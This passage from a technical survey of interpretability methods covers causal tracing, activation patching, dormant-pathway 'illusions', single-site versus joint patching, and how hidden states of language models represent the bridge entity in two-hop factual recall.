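Such a divergence is harmless if it does not affect the output of later layers. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output is unchanged because W(h + v) = Wh. The divergence makes the result misleading when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can still produce the expected answer.

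Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this happens. It assigns an input to class A if any of three neurons is active. The third neuron computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and is active if the result is positive. The natural class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Both give the third neuron a value of 0, so the network classifies them using the other two neurons. Suppose a researcher takes the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), gives the third neuron a value of 0.5 and leaves the other two inactive. The network outputs "A", as intended, but through a neuron that no natural class A input activates. An intervention that looks harmless on the tested prompts can also change the model's behavior on others.

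Grant and colleagues train interventions with a penalty for moving each altered state away from the average of natural states that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence from natural states without making the intervention less accurate. But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and it applies only to interventions that researchers train. Causal tracing has no trained part, so the closest equivalent is to use natural replacement prompts.

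A simpler precaution is to check that altered states resemble natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that the direction and length of its altered states stayed within the normal range. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, show that this check offers little protection. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and tested whether distance from natural states could identify interventions that succeeded through those pathways. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model, because interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce states closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

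Liu and Chen used a better test, which examines later layers. They kept each neuron there within its natural range and measured how much of the model's preference for the answer disappeared. The test worked well when a planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but poorly when only the combination of their values was unusual.

In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no successful swap of a whole hidden state that relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This gives some support to tests that copy states between natural prompts, although the check would miss pathways that use unusual combinations of in-range values. They did not test noise or factual recall, so it is unknown how much of the peak near layer 16 depends on such pathways.

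## What does it prove when a restored state brings the answer back?

Suppose a researcher adds noise to "The Space Needle", restores one clean hidden state, and "Seattle" returns. This shows that the state was enough to recover the answer in that corrupted run, but not that the model needs the state, that no other state would have worked, or that the weights at that layer hold the fact.

### Sufficient, given everything left intact

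The words "is in downtown" are still intact in the corrupted run, and the layers above the restored state compute as usual, so the restored state only has to supply what the noise removed. Restoring the same state might not bring the answer back if those words were corrupted too.

A clean state also carries the results of the clean layers below it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". In a corrupted prompt of random words, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring only the head's output or only the vector for "Peace" does not. Corruption tests, by contrast, identify the neuron, the head and both words.

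Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend treating a successful restoration as evidence that the restored states form a cross-section of the circuit, meaning that all the missing information passes through them. The components that produced this information may be earlier in the model and have no effect when restored alone. A successful corruption test shows that a component was necessary to maintain the answer in the clean run. Neither result implies the other, and both apply only to the difference between the two prompts.

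### Redundant copies and jointly needed inputs

Two toy circuits show how much the tests' results can differ. In the first, components A and B each supply "Seattle", and the model answers correctly if either one works. In the second, A supplies the landmark and B supplies the property being asked about, so the model needs both. The corrupted prompt damages both components in each circuit.

| Test | Redundant copies (A or B) | Jointly needed inputs (A and B) |
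|---|---|---|
| Restore one in the corrupted run | Answer returns | Answer stays wrong |
| Corrupt one in the clean run | Answer survives | Answer disappears |
| Restore both | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| Corrupt both | Answer disappears | Answer disappears |

When two components hold redundant copies of the same information, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has little effect because the other copy remains. When the model needs both components to produce the answer, corrupting either one disrupts it, and restoring only one is not enough to bring it back. A researcher who runs only one kind of test may therefore dismiss components that the other kind would have identified.

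Transformers contain both structures. A later attention head that relies on an earlier one behaves like the second circuit, and backup heads behave like the first. When researchers disable a Name Mover head on the John and Mary task, another head starts copying the name in its place. Such compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that it makes up for about 70% of the loss, so disabling a head that contributes 1 logit would lower the result by only about 0.3. Redundancy is plausible in factual recall too, since Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers that could produce the answer for more than 80% of facts.

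### Sufficient but dispensable

Researchers also test components by ablation, which removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with one from another prompt. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved that patching and ablation measure different quantities. The theorem concerns an idealized model in which each component adds a number to a score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers. If a component contributes c(A) on prompt A and c(B) on prompt B, then:

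- patching it from A into B changes B's score by c(A) − c(B), the contrast between the prompts
- ablating it on B changes B's score by −c(B), which depends only on its level on that prompt

Neither quantity limits the size of the other. In Khemais's example, every component contributes 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B. With only two such components, the scores are 2 and −1, so the model answers the two prompts differently.

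| Change to the run on prompt B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | B's |
| Patch one component from A | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | A's |
| Ablate one component | −0.5 | B's |

Patching either component is enough to produce A's answer, but the model still gives B's answer with either one removed. The answer to prompt A doesn't depend on a single component either. Ablating one leaves a score of 1, and replacing one with its counterpart from B leaves 0.5, so the answer stays the same in both cases.

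Ablation can also have an effect where patching has none. A component that adds 3 to the score on both prompts has a contrast of zero, so patching it changes nothing, but ablating it lowers the score by 3. In factual recall, this could be a component that favors city names for any landmark.

The formulas are exact only if the contributions add up. In a real transformer, ablating an attention head also changes the input to the MLP layer above it, and Khemais derives a correction for this. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, patching one site moved the output past that of the other prompt, yet ablating the site left most answers correct. A weak ablation effect does not by itself show that backup components have taken over, because the worked example produces the same pattern without a repair mechanism.

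### Which claims does each kind of evidence support?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about model internals into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at a higher one.

The first level is association, as when we can read "Seattle" from a hidden state with the logit lens. The second is intervention. A restoration test supports a claim at this level: restoring this state makes "Seattle" more likely, on average, over the tested prompts and with the tested corruption. The third is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt if a particular state had been different.

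Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often describe evidence from a lower level in the language of a higher one. Someone who finds a circuit may call it a key mediator of a behavior, when the experiment shows only that ablating it changes the behavior on the evaluated prompts. Other circuits might pass the same test, so they say the evidence narrows the possible explanations to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that researchers cannot tell apart with the available experiments.

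They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, because a researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one state changed and observe the result. Their warning applies more strongly to interventions that nobody has run and to claims about what a state means. For example, one run can test whether restoring layer 15 recovers "Seattle" on a particular prompt, but showing that layer 15 is where the model recalls the city would also require ruling out alternatives that the run did not test.

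### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

The tests described so far copy whole vectors. To find which part of a vector carries a piece of information, researchers often patch along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally inactive, or dormant.

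Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × the first unit + 2 × the second + 1 × the third. On every natural input, only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Now run the network on 1 and on 5, which give the hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the first two units. The patch transfers the difference of 4 in the first unit, split equally between the two:

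(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as a faithful patch would give. But the change came entirely through the second unit, which no natural input activates. Copying the whole state would have given (5, 0, 5), with the second unit still at 0. Grant and colleagues also built this kind of hidden pathway, through a normally inactive unit, into a small network.

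Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way, in this case making the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the names each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the average preference reversed.

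| What they patched at the last token | Inside the MLP layer at layer 8 | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the component of the direction that doesn't affect later computation, like the first unit in the small network. Removing it should barely change the effect of a faithful direction. That was true in the hidden state, but inside the MLP layer, removing it eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP vector even strengthened the preference for the right name slightly, so the layer does not normally transmit the information that the learned direction seemed to control.

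They found a stronger version in factual recall. For 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, they trained a direction at the last subject token to make the model give, for example, one landmark's location for another. These directions often worked, but they stopped working when the disconnected part was removed. Patching the whole MLP vector had a negligible effect, which agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding that restoring a single MLP layer does almost nothing.

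Makelov and colleagues expect such pathways to be common. Information sent from an early component to a late one passes through the hidden states at every layer between them. An MLP layer in between receives this information even if the layer plays no part in the task, which supplies the disconnected part. The layer's output matrix can usually write in any direction, including one that affects the late component, which supplies the dormant part. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching hidden states, which information can't bypass at a given position, and checking more than the final answer.

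### Replies to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the paper they are replying to.) Their main objection is that a plainly faithful direction also fails the check. In the copying network, that direction is (0, 0, 1), the third unit alone. Patching its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives the right output, 5. But part of this direction is disconnected, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change, so the direction would count as illusory under the check.

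The objection shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself. But it does not explain why, in GPT-2, patching the whole MLP vector failed even though patching a part of it had an effect.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The direction in the MLP layer reversed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 small does the task with 91.6% accuracy. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large fractional change in logit difference can also be trivial. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the difference but changes no answers. For factual recall, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it might have learned only to return one particular answer. Wu and colleagues add that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal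 structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

Both sides find that the hidden state after layer 8 contains the name's position, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the effect is strongest when a direction is overfitted to little data. A later paper, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), tries to prevent the problem by choosing subspaces differently. It selects parts of the hidden state that vary nearly independently, instead of those with the largest patching effect, so that recombining them is less likely to create unnatural states.

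Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make the dispute measurable by comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole state changes the logit difference by 2 and patching one direction changes it by 3, the rest must change it by about −1. Patching only the direction has a larger effect because it leaves out the part that lowers the logit difference. The larger effect does not mean that the direction carries the information more purely.

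Training favors such directions if it keeps rewarding larger effects. On a movie-review task in the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction trained with the usual DAS objective just before the output moved the output three times as far as patching the whole state there. Training DAS to match the whole state's effect removed most of the excess. In earlier layers, learned directions also had effects where whole-state patching had no significant effect, largely by changing attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether these effects should be called illusions.

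Causal tracing copies whole vectors and trains nothing, so it avoids this source of exaggeration, though not the unnatural states that noise can create.

### What patching one place at a time cannot distinguish

Even a faithful patch measures a component's effect only in that run. Suppose patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5. A researcher describing a whole circuit would like to assume that the head still contributes 0.5 after an earlier head has changed. Kadu and colleagues show why patching one place at a time generally can't test this assumption.

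Kadu and colleagues consider two connected sites and summarize each site's output as one number, a for the earlier site and b for the later, so each run is a point in a plane. If the researcher patches the earlier site, the model recomputes the later one. When the connection is affine (a straight-line relation), these runs fall on the line b = ma + c. If the researcher patches the later site, a stays at its clean value, and the runs fall on a vertical line. Single-site patching therefore tests only points on these two lines, which they call arms.

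For example, let the clean point be (0, 0) and let the model recompute b = a. Two possible mechanisms for the output are:

- first mechanism: a + b
- second mechanism: a + b + 5a(b − a)

The extra term is zero whenever b = a or a = 0, so the two mechanisms agree on both lines, and no amount of single-site data can distinguish them. If the researcher patches both sites to reach (1, 2), the first mechanism gives 3 and the second gives 8.

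Kadu and colleagues measured how much single-site patching can miss by counting the independent terms in polynomials of degree three or less. With two sites there are 10 terms. Each line can determine four, but the lines share the clean point, so together they determine 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 and miss three, or 30.0%. With five sites there are 56 terms. Single-site patching determines 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 of them and misses 40, or 71.4%.

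These figures apply to idealized affine connections. If the connection is a normalization step, the hidden terms start at degree five, and if it is a softmax, no polynomial term is completely hidden. In the 185 runs on trained models, single-site patching always had at least some sensitivity to every cubic term. Joint patching had a more than tenfold advantage in 171 of those runs. This shows how visible an interaction would be if it existed, but doesn't establish that the models contain one.

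Kadu and colleagues tested for an actual interaction on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, using S-Inhibition heads as the earlier site and Name Mover heads as the later one. They measured the logit difference Y in four situations:

interaction = Y(both changed) − Y(only the earlier changed) − Y(only the later changed) + Y(neither changed)

"Only the earlier changed" means that the researcher holds the Name Mover's output at its clean value instead of letting the model recompute it. The interaction is zero if the two effects add up. In the median run, its typical size was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect. Individual states deviated more, with a median worst case of 17.4%. The interaction was also small in all eight groups of prompts in a replication, but a comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive.

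So the hidden interaction was possible but mostly absent here. But the test fixes the Name Mover's output, so it does not measure the main role of S-Inhibition heads in the circuit, which is to change what a Name Mover copies. The test also involves copying a name from the prompt, and similar measurements for factual recall could give different results.

### Tracing several components together

Testing components together reveals their role in both toy circuits from the start of this section. Corrupting both redundant copies removes the answer, and restoring both jointly needed inputs brings it back. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since the 9,216 MLP output units in GPT-2 small form about 42 million pairs alone.

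In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) search for influential sets of components without trying every combination. They assign each component a number between 0, which keeps its clean output, and 1, which substitutes its output from the corrupted run. They adjust all these values together to increase the effect on the model's behavior. Penalties push each value toward 0 or 1 and keep the selected set small.

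They compared the dial search with two simpler methods. One ranks components by their separate effects and takes the highest-ranked. The other adds one component at a time, choosing whichever helps most given those already chosen. They used each method to select 40% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium on a gender-bias task. The separately ranked heads scored 0.205, the step-by-step set 0.237, and the dial search 0.233. The dial search took under two minutes, compared with almost six hours for the step-by-step method.

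The gap between 0.205 and 0.237 shows that the components with the largest separate effects need not form the most influential set. The dial search also beat ranking components separately at every set size in a test on 200 facts in two small GPT-2 models. Only the order of the two methods is usable from that test, not the size of the difference, because the published scores reach the thousands even though the stated measure is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1.

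These are corruption tests, so a large score shows that the clean run depends on the set as a whole, but not what each component does. A search that rewards large effects may also select components whose corruption disrupts the model in general. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also testing a proposed circuit by corrupting everything outside it, using prompts that vary all the information the circuit should handle, and checking whether the model still gives the answer. If it does, the circuit is sufficient for those prompts, although it may include components that contribute nothing.

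## Why does the test fail when the subject is not in the prompt?

Causal tracing starts by adding noise to the subject's name. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the subject of the second fact is John Lennon, but the prompt names only the song, so there are no tokens of his name to add noise to.

The same fact can be easy to test in one question and hard to test in another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, contrast "What is the capital city of Spain?" with "What is the capital city of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship?" Both questions require the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. In the first, a researcher can add noise to "Spain" and see which states, when restored, bring back "Madrid". In the second, the only name to add noise to is "Pablo Picasso", and without that name the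 model can't work out the country it needs to find the capital.

### Noising the song damages both hops

Noise on "Imagine" has the same effect in the running example. The model loses the song, so it can't retrieve the performer or, in turn, his wife. Restoring any clean state that carries information about the song, Lennon or Yoko Ono can then recover the answer.

Two imaginary 32-layer models show why this is a problem. In both, the description token "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon at layer 8, and the last token reads from the description token at layer 15. They differ in where they look up his wife:

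- The late-lookup model sends "Lennon" to the last token and looks up his wife there at layer 22.
- The early-lookup model looks up his wife at the description token at layer 12 and sends "Yoko Ono" to the last token. This is possible because "spouse" comes before "Imagine" in the prompt.

A restoration test gives the same results for both models:

| Restored clean state | Content in the late-lookup model | Content in the early-lookup model | Answer in both models |
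|---|---|---|---|
| Description token, layers 0–7 | The song | The song | Returns |
| Description token, layers 8–11 | Lennon | Lennon | Returns |
| Description token, layers 12–14 | Lennon | Yoko Ono | Returns |
| Description token, layer 15 and above | Lennon | Yoko Ono | Stays wrong, because the last token has already read this position |
| Last token, layers 0–14 | Nothing about the song | Nothing about the song | Stays wrong |
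| Last token, layers 15–21 | Lennon | Yoko Ono | Returns |
| Last token, layer 22 and above | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono | Returns |

The only visible boundary is at layer 15, where information moves between the two positions. No boundary appears at layer 12 or layer 22, where the models look up the second fact.

With a longer title, the description token would show a peak. If the song were "Mind Games", restoring "Games" at a low layer would not be enough, because "Mind" would still be noisy. The effect of restoring "Games" would rise once its state contained information about the whole title, and fall once that information had moved to the last token. The peak would mark a point that the information has to pass through, wherever the second lookup happens.

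The severing experiment that Meng and colleagues used for single facts could narrow this down. A researcher could restore the last token at layer 18 and hold its MLP outputs in later layers at their corrupted values. If MLP layers perform the lookup, the answer should return in the early-lookup model but not in the late-lookup one. However, the corrupted MLP outputs come from a run in which the song was unrecognizable, so they might also disturb an answer that was already there.

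### What replacing other words could show

Replacing words gives the researcher more control over which part of the chain changes. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds of replacement to study how strongly a model represents an unnamed singer. For example, "the singer of 'Superstition'", which describes Stevie Wonder, was changed either to "the singer of 'Thriller'", which describes someone else, or to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", which no longer describes Wonder.

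The table shows these replacements and two more, applied to the running example. In each case, the clean run uses the original prompt, and the researcher restores one state from that run while the model processes the changed prompt.

| Changed prompt | Bridge entity | Answer | Restoring the description token | Restoring the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The spouse of the performer of Halo is" | Beyoncé | Jay-Z | Yoko Ono returns if the state holds the song, Lennon or Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono returns once Lennon or Yoko Ono has reached this position |
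| "The spouse of the performer of Mind Games is" | John Lennon | Yoko Ono | No damage to repair | No damage to repair |
| "The spouse of a plagiarist of Imagine is" | None known | None known | An effect shows that this position has taken in "performer" | An effect shows that "performer", or a result that depends on it, has reached this position |
| "The mother of the performer of Imagine is" | John Lennon | Julia Lennon | An effect shows that this position has taken in "spouse" | An effect shows that "spouse", or a result that depends on it, has reached this position |

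Switching to Beyoncé's song avoids unnatural inputs, but it changes both the bridge entity and the answer, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as with noise. Restoring the description token would restore the answer "Yoko Ono" in both hypothetical models.

Replacing "Imagine" with another Lennon song leaves the answer unchanged, so a restoration test has nothing to measure, but the replacement can still serve as a control. Suppose copying a state from the "Mind Games" run into the "Imagine" run leaves the answer as Yoko Ono, while copying the corresponding state from the "Halo" run changes it to Jay-Z. The two Lennon songs are then interchangeable at that point, but the state doesn't necessarily represent Lennon. A state from a low layer might hold only the song's title, from which later layers can still retrieve the performer, and a state from a high layer might already hold Yoko Ono.

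Changing "performer" tests the first hop more precisely. At layer 0, the vector for "Imagine" is the same in both runs apart from any difference in position, so restoring it should have no effect. Restoration can have an effect only at layers where this position has already taken in information from the earlier word. However, a good replacement for "performer" is hard to find. With "plagiarist", the changed prompt has no answer of its own, because nobody is known as the plagiarist of "Imagine". Many natural alternatives still refer to Lennon, who also wrote and co-produced the song.

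Changing "spouse" to "mother" is the only replacement in the table that changes the second hop and leaves the first intact, and it distinguishes the two imaginary models. In the early-lookup model, the description token holds Yoko Ono at layers 12–14 of the clean run and Julia Lennon in the changed run, so restoring it changes the answer. In the late-lookup model, the token holds John Lennon in both runs, so restoring it has no effect. But in a real model, an effect would show only that the position contained information about the word "spouse", which it could have received before any lookup.

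A similar problem arises at the last token. A clean state there could restore Yoko Ono because it already contains her name, because it contains Lennon and the request for a spouse, or because it contains only the request and Lennon is added later. If the researcher also changes the song, to "The mother of the performer of Halo is", a state with only the request should produce Jay-Z. If the model still answers Yoko Ono, that rules out the request-only explanation but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

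### Practical obstacles

Finding the positions to test is harder than with single facts. Researchers can automatically identify the last token of a named subject, but the position where a bridge entity first appears depends on the wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues concentrate on the last token of the prompt because information about the unnamed subject should reach it before the model answers. This position is comparable across prompts, but information about both hops may be mixed together there.

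Unequal prompt lengths are another obstacle. "Imagine" is one word and "Mind Games" is two, so every later token shifts by at least one position. Researchers can match states by role, for example by pairing the final tokens of the two titles, or use only prompts of equal length, which limits the facts they can test.

Names that span several tokens also complicate the measurement. Yang and colleagues measure a model's recall of the bridge entity by the probability of the first token of its name. This distinguishes Stevie Wonder from Michael Jackson. But if a replacement changes "Imagine" to "All of Me", the bridge entity changes from John Lennon to John Legend, and the first token may be "John" for both.

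Models often fail two-hop questions even when they know the separate facts. Liu and colleagues sorted questions from the benchmark MQuAKE by whether each model answered the full question and all of its single-fact parts. The table counts only questions for which the model knew every part:

| Model | Number of hops | Answered correctly | Answered incorrectly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
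| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 298 | 44% |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 178 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 397 | 41% |

Newer models of similar size have the same difficulty. Shi found that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 51–55% of two-hop questions about their own knowledge without writing out intermediate steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a related weakness in a simpler task, finding a birth year through another person. With no background text in the prompt, only transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, and smaller ones stayed near random guessing.

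Even when the model answers correctly, the answer's probability may be too low for the noise to reduce it much. The model may also still answer "Yoko Ono" after the noise because she is a famous spouse, which leaves little to restore. Biran and colleagues remove such guesses by testing shortened prompts. They drop the running example for any model that answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

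Researchers therefore usually trace recall on questions that the model answers correctly. This avoids mistaking missing knowledge for a failed test, but it also selects questions on which the model's mechanism works. The results may not apply to the many questions where the model knows both facts but fails to combine them. Some correct answers may also come from shortcuts that the filters miss.

### Corrupting one state in an intact run

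Liu and colleagues use corruption tests instead, putting one state at a time from the noised run into the clean run. They argue that restoration is unsuitable for multi-hop questions because noise in the input changes the model's whole route to its answer.

Their argument treats the answer's probability as a sum over possible reasoning paths:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(path | prompt) × P(answer | path, prompt)

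They single out a path that resolves each hop in turn and a direct path that recalls the answer without the bridge entity. For the running example, their formula becomes:

P(Yoko Ono) ≈ P(hop-by-hop path) × P(Lennon | Imagine, performer) × P(Yoko Ono | Lennon, spouse)
+ P(direct path) × P(Yoko Ono | direct path)
+ the contribution of all other paths

Suppose the hop-by-hop path has a weight of 0.7 in the clean run and the direct path has a weight of 0.2. The hop-by-hop path has two factual steps, recalling Lennon with a probability of 0.9 and then Yoko Ono with a probability of 0.8. The direct path produces Yoko Ono with a probability of 0.5, and the other paths never produce her. Her total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60.4%. If one corrupted state lowers the probability of Lennon from 0.9 to 0.1 and changes nothing else, her probability falls to 15.6%, a loss of 44.8 percentage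 points.

Now suppose that noise on "Imagine" also lowers the weight of the hop-by-hop path to 0.2. Restoring the same state in the noised run raises the probability of Lennon from 0.1 back to 0.9, but this adds only 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8 percentage points. The state makes the same difference to the first hop in both tests, but the effect is smaller in the restoration test because the path has less weight in the noised run.

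This is a good reason not to treat a weak restoration effect as evidence that a state is unimportant. However, the formula only motivates the design. Liu and colleagues don't estimate the path weights, and a transformer may combine contributions from several routes in one hidden state instead of choosing among them.

The argument also works better for some states than for others. Replacing the last token's state can't affect earlier positions, so the model's computations there stay intact. But replacing the state of a one-word title at layer 0 reproduces the noised run exactly, including its effects on later computation. Even at the last token, a corrupted state could change which earlier positions the model reads from, and so alter the path.

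Corruption tests of this kind still don't isolate the second hop. The corrupted states come from a run in which the model lost the information about the song, so they contain neither Lennon nor Yoko Ono. In both imaginary models, the answer disappears when the researcher corrupts the description token up to layer 14 or the last token from layer 15 on. These are the same states that restored the answer before. The design also can't test whether a state is sufficient, and it can miss redundant copies.

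### Separate replacement in synthetic transformers

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided most of the practical obstacles by inventing the facts. They generated 2,000 entities and 200 relations, gave each its own token, and connected every entity to 20 random others. They then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all the single facts and some of the two-hop questions that follow from them.

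Each question consists of three tokens: the named subject, the first relation and the second relation. In this format, the running example would be "Imagine performer spouse", and the model would predict "Yoko Ono" at the last token. The hidden state at "performer" can represent Lennon, but it can't depend on "spouse", which comes later, so it can't contain an answer worked out from both relations. In the usual English wording, "spouse" comes first, so a hidden state that represents Lennon can also depend on "spouse".

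In their corruption tests, Wang and colleagues tested a state at "performer" by replacing that token with another relation that changed the model's answer, recording the new state at the same position, and putting it into the normal run. They tested a state at "spouse" the same way, replacing "spouse" instead. They measured the share of 300 training questions on which the model's top answer changed.

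They repeated the tests throughout training because the model learned in two stages. In one run, it correctly answered over 99% of its training questions after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions made from familiar facts. It took about 50 times as many steps to become nearly perfect on the new questions. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

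Before generalization, replacing the layer 5 state at the first relation had little effect on the answer. The effect grew much larger during grokking, although the model answered the tested questions correctly throughout. The logit lens could read the bridge entity from that state at both stages, so the state encoded the entity before the answer depended on it. Wang and colleagues infer that the model first memorized most two-hop answers directly and later learned to work them out through the bridge entity.

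After generalization, the logit lens showed that the layer 5 state at the last token represented the second relation, and changing the named subject or first relation did not affect this reading. The lower layers had apparently found the bridge entity at an earlier position and kept the second relation at the last token. The upper layers then combined the two to find the answer. The reading uses only the logit lens's top token, so it could miss weaker information about the bridge entity.

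The model's failure on some two-hop questions supports this account. Wang and colleagues left some facts out of all two-hop training questions, so the model saw them only on their own. It never learned to combine these facts, even after 2 million steps, although its layer 5 states represented the correct bridge entity and second relation. If the second lookup takes place in the upper layers, those layers need their own copy of the fact, and training had not required them to store one. When they made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the model began to answer questions that combined these facts.

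*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that grokking creates a new way of reasoning. The researchers trained transformers with shared layers and gave some of them more varied two-hop examples. These models generalized sooner, and the bridge entity was readable whenever they answered the held-out questions correctly. The paper concludes that the path forms early and that longer training adds more facts to it. But this evidence comes from the logit lens, which had also found the bridge entity in Wang and colleagues' model at a stage of training when replacing that state still made little difference.

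Wang and colleagues' measure counts any change in the answer, even one caused by the replacement disrupting the model. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, applied a stricter criterion. They used invented ten-hop questions to study a model that passes its hidden states through the same four layers six times. They took a question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations, and copied from it the part of a hidden state that identified the current bridge entity. They then checked whether the model gave the specific answer that followed from the new entity.

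Replacing the bridge entity after any of the first five passes produced that answer in 79–99% of cases. Random changes of the same size produced it in 51% of cases after the first pass, so the early result is weak evidence about the bridge entity specifically. After later passes, replacing the entity produced the answer 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points more often than random changes did. In a two-hop version of the test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, also replace the state at the second relation with one from a question that has a different answer, so that the model can't use an answer already present there.

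## Where does the unnamed subject appear inside the model?

Two studies from 2024 looked for the unnamed subject, or bridge entity (John Lennon, for example), in the hidden states of models answering two-hop questions. Yang and colleagues changed the prompt so that it no longer described the bridge entity, and measured whether the model's recall of that entity weakened. Biran and colleagues left the prompt intact and read the hidden states with Patchscopes. Both studies found signs of the bridge entity at the description token.

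### Changing the description

Yang and colleagues built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata and tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", whose bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state h at the description token and defined a recall score:

recall score = log P("Stevie"), with P = softmax(W × normalized h)

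W is the output vocabulary matrix, and "Stevie" stands for the first token of the bridge entity's name. Suppose the lens gives "Stevie" a probability of 0.1% for the "Superstition" prompt and 0.01% for the "Thriller" prompt. The score is higher for "Superstition" by log 10, or about 2.3. Yang and colleagues count a rise of any size as a success.

They changed either the song's title (entity substitution) or the words "the singer of" (relation substitution). Relation substitution is a better control for a simple association between a song and its singer, because the title stays in the prompt. But some replacement phrases are odd, such as "the country which does not have Warsaw as its capital", and unusual wording alone might lower the score.

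The table shows how often the score was higher for the original description, in the layer where this happened most often. The last row reports a separate test of the second hop.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| First hop, relation substitution | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

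Evidence for the first hop is stronger in larger models and varies by question type. In the 70B model, the frequency exceeded 0.8 for 34 of the 52 question types under entity substitution, and reached 1.0 for prompts asking for the president of a country described by its national anthem.

In the 7B model, the 0.71 comes from layer 31, the last layer. No later layer can carry that hidden state to the last token, so it can affect only the word the model predicts right after the song title. The relation substitution peak, at layer 20, is early enough to affect the answer. Yang and colleagues checked their score by adding a comma after the description, where a name would fit naturally. In most middle and late layers, raising the score made the model more likely to continue with the singer's name. This is evidence that the score measures recall, but it doesn't show whether the model uses what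 it recalls.

### Does stronger recall change the answer?

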